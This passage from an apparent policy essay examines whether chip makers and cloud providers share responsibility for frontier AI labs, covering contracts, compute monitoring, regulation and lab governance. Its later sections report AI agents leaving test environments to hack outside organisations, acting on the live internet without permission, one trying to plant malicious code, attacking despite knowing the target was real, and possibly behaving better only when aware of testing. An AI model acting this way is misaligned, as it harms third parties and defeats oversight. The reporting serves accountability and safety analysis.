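Their refusal may also have made some executions worse. States that couldn't get their preferred drugs experimented with others, especially the sedative midazolam. In 2014 Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona. At a Supreme Court hearing the next year, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate a "guerrilla war against the death penalty" that had pushed states toward less reliable drugs. His complaint about the consequences is fair, and a supplier that refuses a customer should think about what the customer will use instead. But the states could have waited instead of choosing to use drugs they trusted less.

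Some states have given up on drugs for at least some executions. Alabama killed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen gas in January 2024, the first execution of its kind. Within two months, three of the largest American producers of nitrogen had said they would not supply it for executions.

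## What chip makers and cloud providers promise, see and earn

The nitrogen producers sold an ordinary gas and had little contact with the prisons that wanted it. Suppliers of compute are much closer to their largest customers. They write rules for these customers, some can see how heavily the chips are used, and several own shares in the labs they supply. Whether a supplier can disclaim responsibility for a lab's conduct depends partly on these details.

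### What customers agree to

Nvidia mostly sells chips, but it also rents out compute, and its standard contract for that service is public. Under Nvidia's Cloud Agreement, last changed in September 2025, the customer "is solely responsible for any User Content that Customer uploads, stores or shares". Nvidia "accepts no responsibility or liability for User Content", even if the customer broke the agreement by sending it. If someone sues Nvidia because a customer's content or product broke the law, the customer generally has to pay for Nvidia's defense and any damages.

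These clauses aren't the legitimate-customer defense, because they don't depend on the customer's reputation. A famous lab and an unknown startup accept the same terms from Nvidia. The clauses also only settle how Nvidia and its customer divide liability between themselves. They can't take away the rights of an outsider whom the customer harms, because the outsider never signed them.

The agreement bars customers from breaking the law, spreading malware, or using the service to promote violence or harm against anyone. They need a separate agreement for any system whose failure could kill or injure people. They also may not provide the service to anyone they have reason to know will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nvidia may investigate misuse, suspend the customer and report what it finds to the police.

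These rules mostly address misuse. The restrictions cover cryptocurrency mining, spam and building products that compete with Nvidia's, but none specifically addresses training a very capable AI model. If a lab legally trained a model that turned out to be good at designing viruses, the training alone probably wouldn't break the agreement. Using the model to make a weapon clearly would.

The standard terms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, forbid illegal and abusive uses and let the provider suspend customers who break the rules, as Microsoft did to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have human rights policies that refer to the UN Guiding Principles. But standard terms are written for all kinds of customers, and the largest labs negotiate their own contracts, most of which are confidential. Microsoft might therefore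 be able to demand much more or much less of OpenAI than its public terms suggest.

The Cloud Agreement also doesn't cover chips that Nvidia sells. The main public rules for those sales are export controls, which cover where the chips go and military and weapons uses, but not how carefully an American lab tests its models.

### Whether any supplier has used the defense

None of these six companies appears to have argued publicly that a lab's good standing clears its suppliers of responsibility for what the lab's models do. People who attribute that argument to them are inferring it from the companies' contracts and the way they talk about customers. The companies may not have needed to make it yet.

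In August 2025, after US prosecutors charged two people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China, Nvidia said that it sold mainly to well-known partners who helped it comply with export rules, and that diverted products would get no service or updates. This is the legitimate-customer defense applied to diversion, the risk that checking buyers reduces most. It doesn't address what a well-known partner might do with chips it is allowed to have.

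When Nvidia's executives talk about the labs, it is usually to investors, and they stress the company's close ties to the labs. In November 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's investments in AI companies by saying, "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Huang meant that the labs' models run on Nvidia's chips. He also recalled delivering what he called the first AI supercomputer to OpenAI, which Nvidia has worked with since 2016.

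Huang resigned in November 2026. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

A company that boasts to investors about supplying the labs would find it awkward to claim later that it was a distant parts supplier with no idea what they were doing. But the boast isn't an admission of responsibility, and almost any supplier likes to name its famous customers.

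### What a chip seller can see

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares selling chips with renting out access to them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, then at Harvard, submitted it as a comment to the US Commerce Department in December 2023. The rules under discussion are meant to keep advanced chips from China's military, but the comparison applies to any customer. A chip exporter controls where the hardware goes first. After that, according to Heim and Egan, it has no oversight of resale and can't monitor or stop what anyone does with the chips.

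The seller still knows how many chips the customer ordered and where it delivered them, and it learns about problems when the customer asks for support. If a company orders 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, the seller can infer that they are for large-scale AI work rather than ordinary business computing.

Nvidia can learn more than this about some labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had announced a partnership with Anthropic on design and engineering. Engineers need to learn something about a customer's models to make a chip and the models work well together, but they wouldn't necessarily learn whether the models are safe.

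Heim and Egan noted that chip makers might one day build mechanisms into the chips to restrict who uses them and how. Nvidia has resisted the most drastic of these, the kill switch. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. This is a serious objection, since a flaw in such a switch could disable computers in thousands of hospitals and banks at once. Still, Nvidia's inability to turn off a chip after selling it is partly a design choice. Like Thales, the company can also still decide whether to make the next delivery. That decision matters a great deal in AI, because a lab that stops getting new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

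### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it deals with the customer for as long as the work lasts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn without reading the customer's code or data. The provider can probably tell from the billing records and basic hardware performance data it already has whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one for users. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day.

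The provider can also estimate how much computation a training run has used, by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose a lab rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of their top speed on average.

1. Together the chips perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
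2. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.
3. If the provider knew only the number of chips and days, which it needs for the bill anyway, it could still work out that the lab had used at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

A provider will almost certainly notice that a customer is training an enormous model, but it has much more trouble finding out what kind of model it is. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. They suggest that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a computer is processing it, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

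| | Chip seller | Cloud provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the customer? | Knows the direct buyer | Knows the account holder |
| Where are the chips? | Knows the first delivery site | Knows, because it runs the data center |
| How much computation has the customer used? | Can only guess from the number of chips | Can estimate it fairly well |
| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Can't tell from the sale alone | Can probably tell, if the work is large |
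| What are the code and data? | Doesn't see them | Doesn't normally look |
| Can it stop the work? | Can refuse future sales and support | Can close the account |

Closing an account is technically easy, but it stops everything the customer runs through it. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't yet block one particular model without looking at what the customer is running. If a lab ran all its models on one cloud and refused to withdraw a dangerous one, the provider might have to cut off every school and clinic that used the others.

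Privacy limits matter less for a well-known lab than for a secretive customer like Unit 8200. OpenAI announces its frontier models, so a cloud provider can know that it trains them without opening its files. The provider still can't see some details, such as what an unreleased model can do or whether the lab skipped a promised test, but it could ask about those before signing a contract.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

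The proposal to apply know-your-customer checks to compute owes much to a paper that Egan and Heim published in October 2023, which drew on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. As they summarized it in their comment to the Commerce Department, cloud providers would verify the identity of anyone using more than a certain amount of compute, watch for fraud and evasion, and restrict access where they found a risk to national security. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had just adopted. Hardly anyone would reach it, so university labs and small companies would be unaffected.

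Heim and Egan proposed cutting off only customers on American blacklists, rather than banning whole countries. They also proposed monitoring smaller customers in case someone was splitting a large training run into pieces.

A few months later, Heim and colleagues went further, arguing that providers should help protect AI models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing, and sometimes deny them service. For example, a provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the lab proved it had notified the government. The rules would also cover companies that supply their own labs, so no one could avoid them by calling the work internal.

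They also pointed out that a provider could add conditions about safe AI development to its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. That makes it harder for a provider to say that only the government can set such conditions.

An identity check alone would accomplish almost nothing with the best-known labs, since a supplier like Microsoft already knows who OpenAI is. The check is useful for exposing a front company or a banned military buyer, which is mainly what Egan and Heim designed it for. A check on what the customer is doing would be more relevant to a frontier lab, but it could only compare the lab's activity with a standard, which someone would first have to write.

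The paper acknowledges that customers could evade the checks by spreading their work over several providers or moving to countries with looser rules. Both problems are more serious for a scheme in one country than for an international one.

American rules have not gone as far as these proposals. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published a proposal in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules took effect. The department does not seem to have completed them since. Restrictions on selling chips to China have had more effect. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data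 center compute in China.

The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute as a threshold, but it puts the main duties on the model's developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. A company doesn't take on those duties merely by renting chips to the developer.

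The American rules mostly concern foreign buyers, and the European ones mostly concern labs. Neither requires a cloud provider to judge whether a well-known American lab is developing its models safely.

### A few very large customers

Nvidia's sales differ greatly from a grocer's sale of sugar to a stranger. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, roughly $700 million a day. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. Of that, according to secwatch.observer, $60.1 billion came from public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, a group Nvidia (2026) calls "Hyperscale".

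Nvidia gets much of its revenue from a few customers. Hudson Labs reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. Total revenue in that period was about $178 billion, so those three paid, or agreed to pay, about $78 billion. In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia said that five direct customers owed 70% of the money it was due from customers.

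A direct customer can be a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else, and a cloud provider may rent the same chips to thousands of companies, so these figures don't show that three labs bought almost half of Nvidia's chips. But the filing lists "AI model makers" among the kinds of direct customers, so Nvidia sometimes deals with labs without a cloud provider in between.

Nvidia also has to plan years ahead. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion by the autumn. It wouldn't commit that much without a good idea of what its main customers intend to build. Buying a data center takes much longer than buying a rifle, which Guns & Guitars could sell Paddock on the day he walked in.

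(US securities regulators have reportedly opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, it is at an early stage and may end without charges.)

### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia also invests in the companies that use its chips. In its July filing, it reported holding $47.9 billion in private companies, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It held about the same amount in public companies, and another $3.3 billion in firms that finance AI infrastructure. Not all of this money is in AI labs or cloud providers, but Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions, in a group of private companies that included AI model makers. One of its older investments was in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. Fortune reported in November 2025 that the stake was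 worth $3.3 billion.

Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion in gains on these holdings in the first half of the fiscal year, most of which it had not yet turned into cash. When a lab it has invested in becomes more valuable, Nvidia can gain both from its shares in the lab and from the chips the lab then buys or rents.

Nvidia helps customers pay in other ways too. It normally expects payment soon after delivery but has given some financially strong customers between 90 days and a year. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, calculated that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in a single quarter. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data center leases for smaller cloud companies. If one of them stops paying rent, Nvidia may have to pay instead, although the companies have set aside $712 million to reduce that risk.

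None of this is sinister in itself. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, and that doesn't make them responsible for drunk driving. But a company about to invest billions of dollars in a lab can ask questions that an ordinary seller can't, and can make the investment conditional on the answers. It also has more to lose by being strict. If Nvidia refused to supply a lab it partly owned, it would lose the sale and damage its own investment.

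### A share of the cloud's revenue

In 2026 Nvidia introduced a program that ties some of its income to how much people use its chips. Nvidia says the program supports the credit of smaller cloud companies so that they can obtain its hardware. Nvidia receives the usual price for the hardware, then a share of what the cloud company earns by renting it out. Sharon AI, one of the first partners, is installing up to 40,000 of Nvidia's chips. Another, Firmus, is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, that could hold up to 170,000.

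Nvidia calls the result "a recurring, usage-linked earnings stream". Its announcement gives no percentage, but suppose Nvidia's share is 10%. If a cloud company in the program cuts off a customer for misuse, and that customer was paying $300 million a year, Nvidia loses $30 million a year until someone else rents the chips. After an ordinary sale, Nvidia would lose nothing right away, because it would already have been paid for the hardware. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want the chips in constant use, whoever is using them.

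The arrangement could also give Nvidia information that a seller would not normally have. To collect its share, it presumably needs to know how much each cloud company earns from the chips. As a partner, it could ask the cloud company to adopt rules about customers' conduct.

This is still far from the "stake in the venture" that counted against Direct Sales, because Nvidia would take a share of mostly lawful business. Nvidia also designed the program for startups, regional companies and other businesses that struggle to finance hardware, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. The announcement doesn't suggest that Nvidia takes a share of what the largest labs pay for compute.

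### Four positions in the supply chain

Suppliers differ in what they know about a lab and how much they could influence it, so talking about them as a group can be misleading.

| Position | Example | Main sources of income | Ways to influence the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | Nvidia | Hardware sales, plus gains on any shares it owns | Refuse or delay the next order; attach conditions to investments |
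| Independent cloud | Oracle, CoreWeave | Rent for compute | Set terms, suspend service or decline to renew |
| Cloud that owns part of the lab | Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Anthropic | Rent, plus gains on the shares | The same, plus any rights that come with the shares |
| Supplier and lab in one company | Google and Google DeepMind | The profits of both businesses | Tell the lab what to do |

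An independent cloud has the simplest relationship with a lab, but it may not have the most power over it. In 2024 Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue, according to CoreWeave's stock market filing. A company that depends so heavily on one customer can't easily threaten to drop it. When the customer is another cloud provider, the company that owns the chips may not know whose model is running on them.

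A cloud provider that owns part of a lab may know more about it, but doesn't necessarily control it. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI. That gives it a large interest in OpenAI's success, but whether it can stop OpenAI from releasing a model depends on the voting rights and contract terms that came with the shares.

Some companies fit more than one row. Nvidia supplies the labs, invests in some of them and, on a smaller scale, does similar work itself. It had committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity, partly to develop its own AI models, such as Nemotron, and in November 2026 it had an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

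Google has the most roles, because it has its own chip business, cloud and lab and also owns part of Anthropic. If one of Anthropic's models causes harm, Google can at least say it was supplying a separate company. It can't say that about its own model, Gemini, because there is no outside customer whose reputation it could rely on.

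## How lawful and well governed the frontier AI labs are

Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft usually supply outside labs, while Google also trains models in its own lab and has no outside customer to point to when it does. Suppliers that used the legitimate-customer defense would be relying on two factual claims about the lab they supply. The first is that it is lawful, meaning it obeys the rules that apply to it. The second is that it is well governed, meaning it makes decisions carefully, looks for its own mistakes and keeps its promises even when that costs money. A lab could easily be lawful but badly governed, especially if few rules apply to it.

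### The laws that bind a frontier lab

The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab with sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

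California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

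Both states let each lab decide how much risk is acceptable. The lab must follow the framework it writes, but it can stay lawful by rewriting that framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. A law of this kind wouldn't have prevented that decision, whether it was good or bad.

Congress has passed no comparable law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves. On June 2, 2026, however, he signed an order on AI security, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Its text states that it creates no licensing requirement.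 Just Security points out that the president couldn't have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

### Two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

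The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks. The company had seen a demonstration and thought it trivial. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them, though it expected that somebody would eventually find one.

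The department lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way of scoring how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic did well on lawfulness. It obeyed an order the same day, even though it thought the order rested on a misunderstanding. The safety of the models is harder to judge because the government never published its evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted in June or gave in too easily two weeks later.

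Anthropic had already fallen out with the Defense Department, which designated it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026 after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was the supplier in that dispute, and it was limiting what a lawful customer could do with its product, much as Lundbeck did with American prisons. A chip maker that judged labs by their standing with the government would have rated Anthropic lower for taking the kind of care over end use that critics want from arms companies.

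### A framework that outsiders can't read

OpenAI seems to have learned from Anthropic's experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that labs can't treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center, a think tank usually aligned with Democrats, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress.

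The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but hasn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules. A drug wholesaler can look up whether a pharmacy is registered and read the rules that come with registration, but a cloud provider can't do the same for a lab, because nobody has published the rules and the government issues no certificate. At most, the provider can find out that the government hasn't blocked the lab's latest model.

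### Risks that no law yet limits

Neither American nor EU law limits how capable a model may be or forbids labs from using AI to build better AI. A lab might break no rule by training a model far beyond anyone's ability to control, provided that it had completed the required paperwork.

The law also covers little of what happens before release. The EU's AI Act exempts research, although much of the danger may arise while a lab is testing a model or using it internally. California's law goes further by making large developers assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, but it doesn't require the state to approve anything. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a nonprofit that studies AI law, said voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility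 into how labs use their models internally.

| Source of rules | What it requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Whether it covers research before release |
| California | A public framework, which the lab must follow, and incident reports | How strict the framework has to be |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | The same |
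| US pre-release access | Officially nothing; in practice, early access for the government | Most of the details, which are secret |

Compliance with safety rules proves less when the rules are a year or two old and largely tell a company to write its own.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organizations. One of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

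According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the two labs voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the labs' replies.

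Some lawyers think the research exemption puts both incidents outside the Act, because they happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, a lab's agent can attack another company's computers during testing without the lab breaking the main European law on AI. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Ordinary computer-crime laws, like those WhatsApp used against NSO, depend heavily on intent, and neither lab seems to have wanted its agents to attack anyone.

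In the United States, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. One of them was the consumer group Public Citizen. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The complaint describes five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

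1. having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
2. developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general
3. deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No statute bans the first two outright. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the theory that Huntington and Cabell County used against the opioid distributors. As that case showed, judges can disagree for years about whether nuisance law covers an industry. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that a court should prevent harms that haven't happened yet. They do have unusually helpful quotations from an industry that is still selling its product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really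 badly" at one in four.

By mid-November, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response. Other suits allege harm that has already happened. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight states sued it in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. Florida has also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. If it did, that was a costly precaution, though the timing makes it hard to tell how voluntary the decision was.

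Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The labs therefore face claims that it's unlawful to continue as well as claims that it's unlawful to slow down together. Anyone can file a complaint, so even many complaints don't prove that a supplier's customer breaks the law. But whether these companies are lawful is less settled than it would be for a hospital.

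### The favorable evidence on governance

The leading labs do several things that few other industries do without long legal pressure. They publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they'll apply. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the risks of Anthropic's models acting against human intentions in important settings, of automating research, and of chemical and biological weapons.

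These documents include facts that make the company look bad. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several from the August report. In one case, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production training run. In another, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Since Anthropic volunteers this much about its own errors, it is probably looking for them. Raytheon, by contrast, wouldn't even tell Amnesty whether it had investigated a bombing.

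Labs also let outsiders assess their risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR has also reviewed individual risk reports from Anthropic, with access to material that the public can't see.

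Those reviews appear to have some effect. When METR published its assessment of an Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models in March 2026, Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public version to change along the same lines. METR was also critical in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the report did not adequately support the argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

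### METR's October review

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk.

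METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review supports Anthropic's conclusion but undermines the comfort a supplier might take from it. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities are still limited, and it said little about whether the safeguards would hold for more capable models. Labs buy compute largely to make their models more capable, so suppliers are helping to remove the limits that METR relied on.

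Anthropic deserves some credit for making this criticism possible. It wrote the report, gave METR the unflattering examples and let METR publish an unfavorable opinion. A lab that had published nothing would have received no such review, and its monitoring might be worse.

### What happened in the tests

Anthropic later checked its records for more incidents like those of the summer. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which its model Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

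This is partly reassuring, since a model that believes it is in an exercise isn't knowingly attacking anyone. It is less reassuring about governance, because nobody noticed the connection in time and the company had to search its records afterwards to learn how often this had happened.

A separate incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organizations without permission, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute said no harm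 resulted.

Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that neither company sells its model in the configuration the institute tested. The institute had also left the models connected to the internet, so it is partly responsible.

Anthropic's 17 actions can't be fairly compared with the other lab's 2 without knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had, and a single run could include several actions. More worryingly, Anthropic's explanation for its own incidents doesn't fully account for these results. When the institute replayed the scenario in October, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but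 they also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because of the test.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

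The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A lab has good reasons to punish leaks, since a stolen model could be dangerous, and researchers can have good motives and still break a sensible rule. But outside testing depends on employees willing to tell the testers where to look. If OpenAI's staff now think an awkward conversation with METR could get them fired, METR will learn less, whichever side was right about the three researchers.

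### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution among the large labs, but on November 18 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from people who work on AI safety to people who want AI to advance faster, and I doubt they would agree on what a safe AI company looks like.

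Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This resembles the excuse of Gardner's arms dealer, but it's a better argument because Anthropic says it went into the business for roughly this reason. The argument still needs evidence that Anthropic makes the other labs more careful rather than just speeding up the race. It also weakens each time the company drops a precaution because its competitors haven't adopted it.

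### Comparing the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade the labs. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, got Ds. The institute isn't neutral, because its president, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. The grades also predate the events of 2026. They are still useful for ranking the labs, because the same panel judged every company by the same criteria.

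| Lab | Grade, December 2025 | In METR's 2026 pilot? | Publicly known problems in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Hacks during testing; most of the actions in the British incident; weak monitoring, according to METR |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Hack of Hugging Face; part in the British incident; disputed dismissals; suits by nine states |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Named in the nonprofits' suit |
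| Meta | D | Yes | Named in the nonprofits' suit |
| xAI (SpaceX) | D | No | Named in the nonprofits' suit |

The labs with the best grades have the longest lists of problems. They may have more accidents because their models are more capable, but they also publish more and let in outsiders who find problems. Hardly anyone who studies the labs believes that xAI is safer than Anthropic, yet ranking them by the last column would suggest that it is. If a supplier trusted a lab less after each disclosure, every lab would also have a reason to disclose less.

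### What a supplier could learn before signing

A cloud provider negotiating with Anthropic could read almost all the material behind this section in a few days. It would learn that the lab obeys orders it dislikes, reports many of its failures and hasn't persuaded its most thorough outside reviewer that its safeguards work. It would find somewhat less about OpenAI, along with an unresolved dispute over how the company treats its safety staff. It would find much less about xAI, and could ask why there is so little.

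Suppliers can sometimes find out more than the public. The Wall Street Journal linked the June directive to security concerns about Fable 5 that Amazon had reported, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic suspends access to new Claude models after U.S. export control directive*. If the report is right, Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, learned of a possible weakness in the lab's product and thought it serious enough to raise, even though selling compute did not let it see the model's inner workings.

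The most useful information is in what labs leave out of their public reports. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the omitted examples, which a supplier that read only the public report would have missed. But Anthropic showed them to METR under an agreement, and a company about to provide billions of dollars' worth of compute is in a better position than a nonprofit to ask. It could request the full risk report, a list of incidents during testing, and the results of outside reviews. It could also ask whether the lab may change its safety framework during the contract with no notice except a post on its website.

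Even an honest lab couldn't tell its compute supplier some things. METR's October review covers models that existed in July. A compute contract can run for years, and the lab signs it to train models that don't exist yet, whose abilities neither side can predict with much confidence. A supplier that checked the lab only before signing would end up supplying a lab with different models and possibly a different safety framework.

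## Whether the labs' good standing clears their suppliers

Suppose a cloud provider reads everything Anthropic publishes, asks about what Anthropic left out, likes the answers and signs a contract. It may then feel entitled to say that whatever Anthropic builds is Anthropic's responsibility.

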